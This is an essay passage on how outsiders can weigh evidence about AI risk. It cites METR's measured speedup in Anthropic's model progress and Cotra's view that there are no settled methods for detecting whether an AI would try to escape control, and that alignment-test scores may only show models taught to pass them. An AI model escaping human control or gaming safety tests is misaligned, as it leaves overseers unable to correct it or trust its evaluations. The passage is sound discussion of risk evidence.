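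METR's study of Anthropic's research contains both measurements and judgment. On one index of AI ability, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. An outsider has no good reason to replace these figures with their own. METR also guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the speedup, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. The outsider should give that guess some weight, as the opinion of well-informed people, without treating it as a finding.

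No comparable measurement exists for the probability of catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra, who earlier forecast when transformative AI might arrive, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing AI companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says "nascent" is a generous description of the science of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether they have just taught their models to pass the tests. She argues that safety standards can't rest on judgments nobody else can inspect.

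A person can also know the evidence well and still reject the field's usual picture of the future. They might expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how capable it becomes. They might even expect AI to automate AI research without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They would want to reform institutions and make society better at withstanding harm, rather than rely entirely on controlling the models.

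This view is more robust than the AAAI panel's lack of alarm in 2009, because it doesn't depend on AI progress staying slow. Someone who holds it could accept all of METR's measurements and still doubt that a catastrophe is likely. Most of the remaining dispute is about what happens after AI becomes very capable, which none of the new institutions has managed to measure.

An outsider should keep a wide range for the overall probability of catastrophe, from well under 1% to some tens of percent, and be suspicious of anyone who claims to have narrowed it much. The field could earn more deference by making predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For example, before each new model comes out, evaluators and companies could publish how many serious incidents they expect it to cause in its first year and how bad they expect the worst to be. After several years, outsiders would know whose judgment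 about incidents to trust, though they'd still have to guess how far that skill carries over to a catastrophe that has never happened.
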